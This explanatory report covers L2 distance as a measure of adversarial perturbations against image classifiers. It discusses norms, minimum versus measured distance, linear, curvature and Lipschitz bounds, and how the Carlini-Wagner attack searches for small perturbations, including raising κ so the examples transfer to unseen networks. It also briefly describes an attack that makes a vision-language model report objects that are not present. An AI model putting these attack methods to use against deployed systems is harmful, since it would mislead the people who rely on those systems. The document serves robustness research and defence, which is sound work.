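# L2 distance as a measure of adversarial distance: what it measures, where it can be compared, and its limits

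## What is an adversarial example, and what is its L2 distance from the original image?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning system gets it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They changed photographs so slightly that a viewer can hardly see the difference, and AlexNet, then a leading image-recognition network, labelled every altered picture in their illustration an ostrich. The idea predates the term, and NIST (2025), the US standards institute, cites 2004 work in which researchers evaded simple spam filters in the same way.

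Current systems still have this weakness. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026), in *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, attacked Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about pictures, without changing any pixel value by more than 4/255 of the full brightness range. In 38% of their image pairs, the model named the object the attackers chose, answered that it was present, and answered that the real object was not.

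Researchers measure how much an image has been altered by the distance between the original and the altered version. Most use one of two measures, according to *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026). One is the L2 distance, which is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two images when each is treated as a list of pixel values. Readers often take a larger distance to mean that the attack was harder and the model is more robust.

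### Images, classifiers and boundaries

A computer represents a grey image as a list of numbers, one per pixel, usually scaled so that 0 is black and 1 is white. A colour image needs three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. The length of the list is the dimension, d. In two standard test collections, d is 784 for the 28×28 handwritten digits of MNIST and 3,072 for the 32×32 colour photographs of CIFAR-10. For Inception v3, a network for larger photographs that takes 299×299 colour images, d is 268,203. A list of d numbers is also a point in a space with d axes, so any two images of the same size have a distance between them.

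A classifier is a function that takes such a list and returns one label from a fixed set. A neural network computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and returns the class with the highest logit. A final step called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1, without changing their order.

As a toy example, suppose a classifier labels four-pixel images "light" or "dark". Its logit for "light" is the sum of the four pixel values, and its logit for "dark" is always 1.8. For the image x = (0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8), the "light" logit is 2.0, which is higher than 1.8, so the classifier labels the image "light", with a softmax probability of about 55%.

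The label changes where the two logits tie, which in this toy example happens at every image whose pixels add up to exactly 1.8. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) defines the boundary between two classes as the set of inputs where their logits are equal. With more than two classes, the top label changes only where the tied logits are also the highest. The decision boundary is flat in the toy example, but it can curve in a deep network.

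### What counts as an adversarial example

Changing the toy image to x' = (0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6) lowers the sum to 1.7, and the classifier labels it "dark". If a person would still call the picture light, x' is an adversarial example. The unmodified x is the source image, and the perturbation is δ = x' − x = (0.1, 0, −0.2, −0.2). Every value in x' must stay between 0 and 1 so that x' is still an image.

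Definitions of an adversarial example differ in what they count as a wrong prediction. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* lists three. The first requires only that the prediction change, the second that the classifier misclassify x', and the third that the prediction for x' differ from the true class of x. Under the third, even a perfect classifier can have adversarial examples, because a large enough change turns a picture of one thing into a picture of another. All three definitions agree in the usual setting, where the classifier is right about the source image and the perturbation is too small to alter what the picture shows. If the classifier already mislabels the source image, the attacker doesn't need to change anything and the distance is zero.

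An attack can also be untargeted, accepting any wrong label, or targeted, in which case it must reach one class picked in advance. This choice greatly affects the distance. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) attacked an MNIST network and tried every wrong digit as the target. With one of their better-performing attack settings, the average L2 distance was 1.94 for the easiest target, 3.47 for a target drawn at random and 6.03 for the hardest. The easiest-target figure corresponds to an untargeted attack, which can take whichever of the nine wrong digits is closest. A reported distance is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which kind of attack produced it.

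### The L2 distance and two other norms

The L2 distance between x and x' is

‖x' − x‖₂ = √( (x'₁ − x₁)² + (x'₂ − x₂)² + … + (x'_d − x_d)² )

For the toy image the squared differences are 0.01, 0, 0.04 and 0.04. They add up to 0.09, and the square root is 0.3.

The same literature also uses two other measures. L0 counts how many coordinates changed, which here is 3. L∞ (read "L-infinity") is the largest change to any single coordinate, which here is 0.2. All three measures are Lp norms, and they can rank the same two perturbations differently by size. Each perturbation in the following table turns the toy image from "light" to "dark".

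| Perturbation δ | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0, −0.2, −0.2) | 3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| (0, 0, 0, −0.3) | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| (−0.15, −0.15, −0.15, −0.15) | 4 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| (−0.2, −0.2, −0.2, −0.2) | 4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The top three rows tie under L2, although one of them darkens a single pixel heavily and another dims the whole picture a little. L∞ separates these three, but the top and bottom rows tie under L∞ and differ under L2. No row is the smallest under every norm. This is why the textbook treatment in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) requires a robustness claim to specify both the norm and the permitted size.

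For an image with d values, the L2 distance is at least the L∞ distance and at most √d times it. It reaches the upper bound when every value changes by the same amount. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) uses this bound to convert an L∞ limit into an L2 limit. For 224×224 colour images, d is 150,528 and its square root is about 388, so a limit of 3/255 per value allows an L2 distance of up to about 4.6, which the paper rounds to 5.

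Readers need to check how each paper counts pixels and scales their values before comparing figures. Carlini and Wagner count a colour pixel once under L0 even if all three of its values change, whereas an earlier attack they compared with their own counted each value separately. They also measure distances on a 0-to-1 scale, so changing one greyscale pixel from black to white gives an L2 distance of 1. On a 0-to-255 scale, the same change gives 255.

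### Distance, squared distance and root-mean-square distortion

Papers report three different quantities under similar names. One is the L2 distance itself, and another is its square, which is 0.09 for the toy perturbation. Attack programs often minimise the square because it is easier to handle and reaches its minimum at the same point. Carlini and Wagner minimise the square but report the unsquared distance.

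The third quantity is the root-mean-square distortion, which averages the squared differences before taking the root:

root-mean-square distortion = √( sum of squared differences / d ) = L2 distance / √d

For the toy image, the root-mean-square change is 0.3 / √4 = 0.15. This measures the typical change per coordinate, while the L2 distance measures the total length of the perturbation.

Szegedy and colleagues designed their attack to minimise the L2 norm but published the root-mean-square figure. Their MNIST images have 784 pixels, so multiplying that figure by √784, or 28, gives the average L2 distance. The table gives their averages, each measured after the attack had reduced a model's accuracy on its training images to zero. Weight decay is a penalty that keeps a model's weights small.

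| Model | Test error | Root-mean-square distortion | L2 distance (× 28) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak weight decay | 7.4% | 0.062 | 1.74 |
| Linear, medium weight decay | 9.4% | 0.1 | 2.80 |
| Linear, very strong weight decay | 20% | 0.14 | 3.92 |
| Network, two hidden layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 | 1.62 |
| Network, two hidden layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 | 1.82 |
| Classifier on top of an autoencoder | 1.9% | 0.086 | 2.41 |

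The model with the largest distance also makes by far the most mistakes on ordinary digits. A perturbation's direction matters as well as its length. Random noise with a root-mean-square size of 0.3, about five times that of the adversarial perturbations for the smaller two-layer network, fooled that network on only 5% of images.

For AlexNet the same authors give an average distortion of 0.006508 over 64 photographs. That looks like a ninth of the smallest MNIST value. If the average runs over all 150,528 values of a 224×224 colour image, though, the L2 distance is about 2.5, which is more than four of the six MNIST models needed. (What dimension does to such comparisons is a subject of its own.)

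It is sometimes unclear from a paper's notation whether a distance is the L2 norm or the root-mean-square. In one experiment, Szegedy and colleagues scale their perturbations to a distortion of 0.1, using a formula that divides by the L2 norm. Taken literally, the formula would shrink the perturbations to an L2 distance of 0.1, or 0.0036 per pixel. It gives the stated distortion only if the symbol stands for the root-mean-square. Carlini and Wagner describe L2 as "Euclidean (root-mean-square)" distance, as if the two were the same, but their formula does not divide by d.

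*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) states that its "ℓ2 distance" is a root-mean-square figure, but its account of one defence for large photographs is hard to follow. The text gives the perturbation limit as 0.05 in root-mean-square terms and 0.01 in the "normalized" L2 of the defence's designers, while the summary table lists 0.005. On 299×299 colour images, if the average is taken over all values, 0.005 corresponds to an L2 distance of about 2.6 and 0.05 to about 26.

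### Measured distance and minimum distance

The attack on the toy image found an adversarial example at an L2 distance of 0.3, but a closer one exists. To cross the boundary, the pixel sum has to fall from 2.0 to just under 1.8, and lowering all four pixels equally achieves this with the smallest L2 distance. Lowering each pixel by 0.05 brings the image to the boundary at a distance of √(4 × 0.0025) = 0.1, and any further reduction changes the label.

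The measured distance, 0.3, is the L2 distance from the original image to the adversarial example that a particular attack found. The minimum distance, 0.1, is the distance from the same image to the nearest adversarial example for the same classifier, whether or not any attack finds it. The minimum distance depends only on the image, the classifier and, for a targeted attack, the chosen class. The measured distance also depends on the attack, including its settings and how long it runs.

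In the toy case, the minimum distance is easy to calculate by hand. Paiton and colleagues call the exact solution infeasible for deep networks, so researchers search for adversarial examples instead. Any example they find is at least as far away as the nearest one, so its distance is an upper bound on the minimum, as Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) state in *Adversarial Frontiers*. A better attack can bring this bound closer to the minimum. A proof can give a lower bound by establishing a distance within which no adversarial example exists, but Carlini and Wagner found proofs much harder to carry out in practice.

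Papers do not always distinguish the distance they measured from the true minimum distance. Szegedy and colleagues label their column of results "Av. min. distortion", but they explain that their search is exact only when the loss function, which scores the classifier's error, is convex (bowl-shaped, so any local minimum is the lowest point). The three linear models in the table meet that condition. For the other three models, the figures are measured distances, and the true minima may be smaller.

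### Three ways of reading the number

Researchers attach three meanings to an L2 adversarial distance. The most literal, used by Paiton and colleagues, is the distance from the source image to a decision boundary. In their tests on CIFAR-10 images, perturbations with an L2 length of 0.25, which typically change each pixel value by little more than one brightness step in 255, cut an ordinary network's accuracy from 95.25% to 1.91%. A network that had also trained on adversarial examples had boundaries farther from the images, and its accuracy fell only from 90.83% to 79.93%.

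Others treat the distance as a measure of difficulty. In *Can Intelligent Hyperparameter Selection Improve Resistance to Adversarial Examples?*, Burkard and Lagesse (2019) say that one model has greater "adversarial resistance" than another if its closest adversarial example is farther away. They also use "adversarial distance" to mean the Euclidean distance between a source image and its adversarial example, though the term had an earlier meaning that did not involve L2.

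L2 distance can also be used to indicate how much of the change a person would notice. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner write that two images with a small distortion under L2 or L∞ will look identical. Carlini and Wagner had been more guarded in 2016, when they wrote that no distance metric matches human perception perfectly and left the search for a good one to later research.

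## What does the distance say about the classifier?

The minimum distance is the distance from the source image to the nearest decision boundary. A straight line from the source image x to any adversarial example x' crosses a boundary, because the labels at its two ends differ. The crossing point is no farther from x than x' is, so no adversarial example can be closer than the nearest boundary point. Just past that point the label is different, so there are adversarial examples at practically the same distance.

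This argument assumes that the classifier is right about x, and it leaves out the limits on pixel values. If the nearest boundary point has a pixel darker than black, the nearest valid adversarial example is farther from x.

This quantity has several names. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) calls it the robustness of the classifier at x. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) calls it the input margin and gives "minimum distortion" and "robust radius" as synonyms. The paper defines the margin as the largest radius around x within which the label never changes.

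### The formula for a linear classifier

A linear classifier with two classes computes one score, f(x) = w·x + b, where w is a list of weights, one per coordinate of the input x, and b is a constant. The term w·x is the sum of each weight times its coordinate. The classifier picks one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. The boundary is the set of inputs where the score is zero, which is a straight line for two coordinates and a flat surface for more.

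To reach the boundary, a perturbation δ has to cancel the score, so w·δ = −f(x). The product w·δ equals ‖w‖ times ‖δ‖ times the cosine of the angle between them, and a cosine is never larger than 1. Hence ‖w‖ ‖δ‖ must be at least |f(x)|, which gives

minimum distance = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖

The smallest L2 perturbation that moves x to a linear classifier's boundary is δ = −f(x) w / ‖w‖², which is parallel to w and perpendicular to the boundary. *Evading classifiers in discrete domains with provable optimality guarantees* (2018) derives the formula from Hölder's inequality, which also covers other norms. For L∞, the minimum distance is |f(x)| divided by the sum of the absolute weights.

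Suppose an image has two pixels, x = (0.6, 0.8), and the classifier has w = (3, 4) and b = −4. The score is 1.8 + 3.2 − 4 = 1, and ‖w‖ = √(9 + 16) = 5, so the minimum distance is 1/5 = 0.2. The perturbation is (−0.12, −0.16), which takes the image to (0.48, 0.64), where the score is zero. The same formula gives 0.1 for the four-pixel image in the previous section, where the score is 0.2 and the weights are all 1, so their norm is 2.

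### More than two classes

With more classes, each rival has its own boundary with the predicted class. For a linear classifier, the distance to the boundary with rival k is the gap between the two logits divided by the norm of the difference between their weights. The minimum distance is the smallest of these values:

minimum distance = smallest over k of (logit of predicted class − logit of k) / ‖w_predicted − w_k‖

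The class with the nearest decision boundary is not always the one with the second-highest logit. We can call the two classes in the two-pixel example A and B, and add a class C whose logit is below A's by 8x₁ − 6x₂ + 1.5. At (0.6, 0.8), C's logit is 1.5 below A's and B's is 1 below, so B ranks second. But the weights in the gap between A and C have a norm of 10, which puts the boundary with C 0.15 away and the boundary with B 0.2 away. The smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class therefore changes it to C.

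A targeted attack has to make its chosen class score higher than every other class, including any that passes the original class along the way. The distance to the boundary between the original and chosen classes is therefore a lower bound on the distance a targeted attack needs.

### The first-order approximation for networks

In a neural network the logits are not linear functions of the pixels, but over a short enough distance they are nearly so. Write g(x) for the logit gap between the predicted class and a rival. Its gradient, ∇g(x), lists how fast the gap changes as each pixel value changes, and the norm of the gradient is the rate of change in the steepest direction. Near x, the gap after a perturbation δ is roughly g(x) + ∇g(x)·δ. This is a linear classifier with the gradient in place of the weights, so

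minimum distance ≈ g(x) / ‖∇g(x)‖

again taking the smallest value over all rivals. *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (2018) reaches the same formula by replacing the boundary with a flat surface that touches it. DeepFool turns the formula into an attack by applying it repeatedly, recomputing the gradient after each step.

A large distance estimate can come from a large gap between the two classes' logits or from a small gradient of that gap. Even when the gap is large, the boundary can be close if the gap falls steeply as the input changes.

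### When curvature makes the estimate wrong

The approximation uses only the gap and gradient at the source image, but the gap's rate of change can vary on the way to the boundary. The table shows four cases with a single input coordinate, which changes by t. In all four, the gap starts at 1 and initially falls at a rate of 2 per unit of t, so the formula gives 0.5 each time.

| Logit gap after a change of t | First-order estimate | True minimum distance |
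|---|---|---|
| 1 − 2t | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 − 2t − 4t² | 0.5 | 0.31 |
| 1 − 2t + 0.75t² | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 1 − 2t + 1.5t² | 0.5 | no boundary exists |

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, worked out how far such bending can move the boundary. They treated a two-class network's loss as a quadratic function around the image. Let c be the rise in loss needed to change the label, G the norm of the loss gradient and ν the largest curvature in any direction. Then

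minimum distance ≥ (G/ν) × (√(1 + 2νc/G²) − 1)

They also give an upper bound of the same form, with G replaced by the component of the gradient along the most curved direction. Both bounds shrink as ν grows. The algebra also applies to a logit gap. With c = 1, G = 2 and ν = 8, the lower bound is 0.31, as in the second row of the table. As ν approaches zero, the lower bound approaches c/G, the first-order formula.

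To check that curvature matters in practice, the same researchers trained a network with a penalty on the curvature of its loss. The network kept 36.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under an attack that could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. Accuracy under the same attack was 0.0% with ordinary training and 43.7% with adversarial training (training on adversarial examples). The penalty lowered accuracy on unmodified images from 94.9% to 81.2%. These are L∞ results from 2018, but Paiton and colleagues have since measured boundary curvature directly and also found flatter boundaries after adversarial training. They found that the boundaries of ordinarily trained networks near test images curved towards the image in some directions and away from it in others.

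The first-order estimate should therefore be more accurate for adversarially trained models. One sign of this is that an attacker gains less by recomputing the gradient. In the 2018 experiments, with a limit of 4/255, an ordinary network kept 38.0% accuracy against a single gradient step but 0.2% against 20 steps. After a short period of adversarial training, the figures were 61.0% against one step and 56.9% against 20.

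An estimate can be poor even when the curvature at the source image is zero. Many networks use ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero and leave positive ones unchanged. The logits of such a network consist of linear pieces, so their curvature is zero at almost every point, but the gradient jumps from one piece to the next. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore measured how the gradient changes over a short step instead of at one point. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) likewise requires a robust network to combine a large gap in the loss, a small gradient and a small error in the linear approximation.

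### Why the distance is not a measure of confidence

Multiplying all the logits by the same positive constant doesn't change their order or the inputs where any two of them tie. The labels, the boundaries and the minimum distance therefore stay the same. In the formula, the constant multiplies both the gap and the gradient, so it cancels out.

Scaling the logits does change the softmax probabilities. In the two-class version of the two-pixel example, the logit gap is 1 and the classifier gives its chosen class a probability of 73%. Multiplying all the logits by 10 raises that probability to 99.995%, and dividing them by 10 lowers it to 52%. The nearest boundary is 0.2 away in all three cases, so a developer can make a model look far more certain without making it any harder to fool.

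Networks can also misclassify adversarial examples with high confidence. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attacked an MNIST network with changes of 0.25 per pixel. The network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

Within a single model, the logit gap can show which images are closer to a boundary. Ngnawé and colleagues used an attack to estimate the distance to the boundary for 10,000 test images, then compared how the distances and the logit gaps ranked the images. The correlation was strong for most of the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 models they tested, reaching 0.86, but two CIFAR-10 models were exceptions. Their main results use L∞ distances.

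Some correlation between the logit gap and the L2 distance is to be expected because a network's last layer is linear. If the classes' weight vectors are equally far apart, the gap is proportional to the distance to the decision boundary, measured in the network's internal features. But earlier layers can stretch or compress distances differently for different images. Rescaling a model's logits changes the gaps without changing their ranking, so raw gaps cannot be meaningfully compared between models.

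### A lower bound from the Lipschitz constant

The first-order formula can overestimate the minimum distance because the gap may start to fall faster farther out. A limit on how fast it can fall anywhere removes this risk. Suppose the gap g changes by at most K for each unit of L2 distance:

|g(x + δ) − g(x)| ≤ K ‖δ‖

An adversarial example for that rival needs the gap to fall from g(x) to zero, a change of g(x). So K ‖δ‖ must be at least g(x), and

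minimum distance ≥ g(x) / K

The Lipschitz constant of the gap is the smallest K for which the gap never changes by more than K times the distance moved. With several rivals, each has its own gap and constant, and the bound is the smallest ratio of gap to constant. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, picture the bound as a double cone with its tip at the source image. The gap stays inside the cone, so it cannot reach zero before the cone does.

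For a smooth function, K is the largest gradient norm in the region considered, while the first-order formula uses only the gradient at x. The Lipschitz bound is therefore never larger than the first-order estimate. For a linear classifier, the gradient is the same everywhere, so the bound is exact.

The bound depends on the region used to find K. In the second row of the earlier table, where the gap is 1 − 2t − 4t², the slope keeps getting steeper, so no single K works for the whole line. But within a radius R of the source image, the steepest slope is 2 + 8R. A guarantee based on a local constant holds only inside that constant's region, so the bound is the smaller of g(x)/K and R.

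| Radius R | K within the radius | g(x)/K | Guaranteed distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.8 | 0.36 | 0.1 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

The best guarantee is 0.25, somewhat below the true distance of 0.31.

Some papers state the constant for the whole list of logits instead of for one gap. If the list changes by at most L per unit of input distance, the difference between two of its entries changes by at most √2 × L, and the bound becomes g(x) / (√2 L). *Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity* (2024) uses this form. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, also rearranges the inequality to give the minimum logit gap a network needs to guarantee a chosen distance. Scaling up the logits doesn't help, because it raises the constant by the same factor.

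K is hard to find for a deep network. Multiplying the constants of the individual layers gives a valid K, but Weng and colleagues note that it is often far too large, which makes the guaranteed distance very small. They instead sampled gradients around the image and estimated the largest one statistically. This method works for large networks, but it only estimates the lower bound and proves nothing about a particular image. A proven lower bound, known as a certified radius, requires a K that is certain to be large enough, or another kind of proof.

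### The worst direction and a random one

The minimum distance measures how far the boundary is in the worst direction only. If an input is at minimum distance r from a linear classifier's boundary, the distance in another direction is r divided by the cosine of the angle between that direction and the shortest path. In the two-pixel example, darkening only the first pixel requires a change of 0.33, compared with 0.2 along the shortest path.

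With thousands of pixels, the difference in length between random noise and the worst-case perturbation is much larger. The squared cosines between the worst-case direction and d perpendicular axes add up to 1, so they average 1/d. A random direction has the same average squared cosine, so its cosine with the worst-case direction is typically about 1/√d in size. Random noise must therefore be about √d times as long as the worst-case perturbation to reach the decision boundary.

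A CIFAR-10 image has d = 3,072 pixel values, so √d is about 55. If the nearest boundary is 0.25 away, a typical random perturbation needs an L2 norm of nearly 14 to reach it. That is a root-mean-square change of about 64 brightness steps per pixel value, compared with about 1 for the smallest perturbation that reaches the boundary.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that this √d relation holds with high probability for linear classifiers and for others whose boundaries are flat enough. The factor √d gives only the order of magnitude, because the distance to the boundary varies a lot between random directions. For a linear classifier with d = 3,072, the distance is more than 82 times the minimum in half of all random directions, and less than 28 times in one in twenty. These figures count moves both ways along each line; going only one way,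 half of the directions lead away from the boundary and never reach it. The theorem's constants are looser still, allowing anything from about 17 to 1,800 times the minimum at the setting the paper uses for its plot.

The flatness condition is also very strict for a single random direction. The paper measures curvature by the largest ball that fits on either side of the boundary at its most sharply bent point. At the same setting and d = 3,072, the radius of that ball would have to be about 17 million times the minimum distance. The condition is sufficient but may not be necessary. *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* (2017) explains that if the boundary bends towards the source image, a given direction reaches it sooner than it would reach a flat boundary. If the boundary bends away, the direction reaches it later.

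Fawzi and colleagues tested a related prediction experimentally. They let an attacker choose the best perturbation among all combinations of m independent random directions, for which the theory predicts a factor of √(d/m). When m is one hundredth of d, the predicted factor is 10. Across four image networks of the time, including one for MNIST and one for CIFAR-10, the average ratio was between 4% and 10% above the prediction. An attacker restricted to combinations of about 31 random directions on CIFAR-10 therefore needs roughly 11 times the minimum distance, far less than with a single random direction.

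Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, tested classifiers on random noise. For a linear classifier, the error rate at a given noise level determines the minimum distance to the boundary. If Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per value causes errors 1% of the time, the boundary must be 2.33 standard deviations away, at a distance of 0.23. On CIFAR-10 such noise has a typical length of 5.54, which is 24 times that distance. The ratio is below 55 because only rare noise samples cause errors at this rate; noise with a typical length 55 times the minimum distance would cause errors about 16% of the time.

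For most of the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images tested, the measured distance was close to the linear prediction, although the attack did not search beyond a distance of 1. The classifier labelled 0.1% of noisy copies of one panda photograph "miniature poodle". The linear model predicted a poodle boundary at 0.246, and a targeted attack found one at 0.189. An untargeted attack found a different wrong class at 0.024, so even a good prediction for one wrong class can be much larger than the minimum distance.

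Small perturbations can also fool a classifier in directions other than the worst one. For each test image, Paiton and colleagues searched for the nearest boundary, then for the nearest one at right angles to the first direction, and so on for 50 directions. Perturbations with an L2 length of 0.25 cut an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 1.91% along the first direction and 10.48% along the tenth. In an adversarially trained network, perturbations of length 1 cut accuracy to 36.33% along the first direction and 73.57% along the tenth. These results count against an early idea that adversarial examples are isolated points.

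Because random noise mostly misses these directions, training on it is an inefficient defence. Goodfellow and colleagues trained MNIST networks on digits with 0.25 randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel, and the error rate under their one-step attack was still 86.2%. Training on adversarial examples reduced it to 17.9%. Training on noise can still move the boundary. Ford and colleagues found that training with Gaussian noise increased both the average distance and the tolerance to noise, though it increased the distance less than adversarial training did and noise tolerance more.

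## How does an attack look for the smallest distance?

Most attacks that report an L2 distance are trying to solve one problem. They look for the perturbation δ with the smallest ‖δ‖ for which

- the classifier gives x + δ a wrong label (or, in a targeted attack, the chosen label t), and
- every value of x + δ stays between 0 and 1.

Szegedy and colleagues posed the problem this way in 2013, and Scionis and colleagues posed it in much the same way in 2026. A minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest such perturbation. A fixed-budget attack instead sets the largest allowed size in advance, called the budget ε, and looks for a perturbation within that limit that causes an error. Most of the attacks described here need full access to the network because they use its gradients to find which pixel changes move the logits fastest.

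The condition on the label makes the problem hard. A label stays the same almost everywhere and changes abruptly at the decision boundary, so it has no gradient to follow. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues point out in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* that a fixed budget is easier to handle. If a perturbation is too long, the attack can shorten it to length ε. There is no similarly simple way to move a point into the misclassified region, because the region's shape is unknown. A deep network's boundary can also bend, so several points on it may each be closer to x than the boundary points around them. A search that improves in small steps can stop at one of these points and miss the closest one.

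### Replacing the condition with a penalty

Szegedy and colleagues replaced the condition on the label with a penalty. They minimised

c‖δ‖ + loss(x + δ, t)

where the loss is small when the network favours class t. A common choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives to t. They ran L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method, in a version that keeps each value within set limits, and repeated the search for different values of c. The paper describes a search for the minimum c that reaches the target. By its own formula, though, a larger c favours shorter perturbations, so the shortest successful one should come from the largest c that still works.

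Carlini and Wagner kept the penalty but changed the loss and the way the attack enforces the pixel limits. Their L2 attack minimises

‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ)

so c now multiplies the penalty instead of the distance. In a targeted attack the penalty is

f(x') = max( highest logit of any other class − logit of t, 0 )

A targeted attack measures the gap between the highest other logit and the logit of its target class t, and this gap counts as zero once t has the highest logit. An untargeted attack uses the original class's logit minus the highest other logit.

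The four-pixel "light" or "dark" classifier from the start of the report shows the effect of c. The "light" logit leads by 0.2, and the shortest way to the boundary is to lower all four pixels equally. A perturbation of length r in that direction reduces the lead by 2r, so the attack minimises r² + c · max(0.2 − 2r, 0). If c is below 0.1, the minimum is at r = c, short of the boundary. If c is 0.1 or more, the minimum is on the boundary, at the true minimum distance of 0.1. The table compares this penalty with cross-entropy.

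| c | Perturbation length, logit gap | Perturbation length, cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 (still "light") | 0.03 (still "light") |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.05 (still "light") |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.37 |

Cross-entropy keeps falling as the network's confidence in the wrong class grows, so a larger c keeps pushing the image past the boundary, and only one value of c gives the right distance. The logit gap loss stops falling at zero, so every c above the threshold gives the same distance.

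### Searching for the weight c

For a linear classifier, the smallest c that works is twice the minimum distance divided by the gradient norm of the logit gap. It therefore varies by image and model, and multiplying all the logits by 10 cuts it to a tenth. When Rony and colleagues ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on MNIST, the best c ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a ratio of about 65,000 to 1. Adversarially trained models often needed a larger c. Either more distant boundaries or smaller gradients would increase c in the formula.

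The attack therefore uses binary search to choose c separately for each image. It picks a value, runs the optimiser, then lowers c after a success and raises it after a failure. Carlini and Wagner's comparison of loss functions used 20 rounds of this search with 10,000 optimisation steps each, or 200,000 steps per attack.

Their rule is to use the smallest c that works. To check it, they attacked MNIST images with values of c from 0.01 to 100. The attack rarely succeeded when c was below 0.1. It always succeeded when c was above 1, but the adversarial examples it found were more distant. The toy example doesn't show this second effect because its exact minimum stays the same. A real optimiser moves in steps, and when c is large, its early steps follow the steepest fall in the penalty and are barely affected by the distance, so it can end up at a more distant part of the boundary.

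The smallest c that worked gave a distance within 5% of the best in 70% of cases and within 30% in 98%. "Best" means the shortest distance the same attack reached with any c, so these figures do not show how close the attack came to the true minimum. To reduce the risk of a poor local solution, Carlini and Wagner also restart the search from random points that are no farther from the source image than the closest adversarial example found so far.

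### Keeping pixel values valid

An attack must also keep each pixel value between 0 and 1. It can clip the values after every step, but this disturbs optimisers that carry momentum from earlier steps. It can instead clip them inside the penalty function, but once a value is far beyond 1, small changes to it don't affect the penalty, so the penalty provides no gradient to bring it back.

Carlini and Wagner avoid both problems by giving each pixel value a new variable wᵢ:

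xᵢ + δᵢ = ½ (tanh(wᵢ) + 1)

The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so the pixel value, (tanh(wᵢ) + 1)/2, lies between 0 and 1 whatever wᵢ is. The optimiser can therefore change wᵢ freely. A mid-grey pixel of 0.5 corresponds to wᵢ = 0, and a pixel of 0.9 to wᵢ = 1.10. Carlini and Wagner used Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, because it was much faster than the two alternatives they tried and gave equally good results.

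This choice made only a small difference when the penalty was the logit gap. On MNIST, with the easiest target class, the average distance was 1.94 with tanh, 1.95 with clipping after each step and 2.18 with clipping inside the penalty.

### How much the loss function matters

Carlini and Wagner tested seven penalty functions on 1,000 attack instances. On MNIST, with the tanh change of variables and the easiest target class, the mean distance was 2.46 with cross-entropy and 1.94 with the logit gap. Both penalties succeeded every time, but cross-entropy, the loss that earlier papers had most often suggested, made the same network look about 27% more robust. For random and hardest targets, the cross-entropy distances were 25% and 29% larger.

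Three penalties that use the softmax probabilities directly did even worse. They failed on 14% to 23% of instances even with the easiest target, and their mean distances, counting only successful attacks, were between 4.5 and 5.0.

Carlini and Wagner attribute the poor results to the weight c. On the straight line from a source image to its adversarial example, the target's logit rises almost linearly, but its probability stays near zero for much of the way and then climbs steeply. In one case they measured, the gradient grew by a factor of about 500,000, from about 2⁻²⁰ near the source image to 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example. A c large enough to start the search is therefore far too large near the boundary, where it outweighs the distance term. For one of the penalties, the average c was a million.

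This explanation applies more to penalties that use the probability itself than to cross-entropy, because the logarithm in cross-entropy keeps the gradient sizeable even when the target's probability is tiny. Cross-entropy still has the drawback shown in the toy table, and a search over c can correct for it only as finely as it samples c.

### The confidence setting κ

The full version of the penalty has one more setting, κ (kappa):

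f(x') = max( highest logit of any other class − logit of t, −κ )

With κ = 0, the penalty stops falling once the logit of class t equals the largest other logit. With a larger κ, it keeps falling until the logit of t exceeds the largest other logit by κ. The resulting perturbation is longer, but the classifier makes the mistake with more confidence. For a linear classifier with logit gap g and gradient norm ‖w‖, the distance rises from g/‖w‖ to (g + κ)/‖w‖. In the four-pixel example, setting κ to 0.2 doubles the distance from 0.1 to 0.2.

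Attackers raise κ so that their adversarial examples also fool a second network that they cannot inspect. Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST networks on different halves of the training data and attacked one of them. The share of adversarial examples that also fooled the other network rose steadily with κ and came close to 100% at κ = 20. When the second network had been trained with defensive distillation, which is meant to resist attacks, they needed κ = 40 to get close to 100%.

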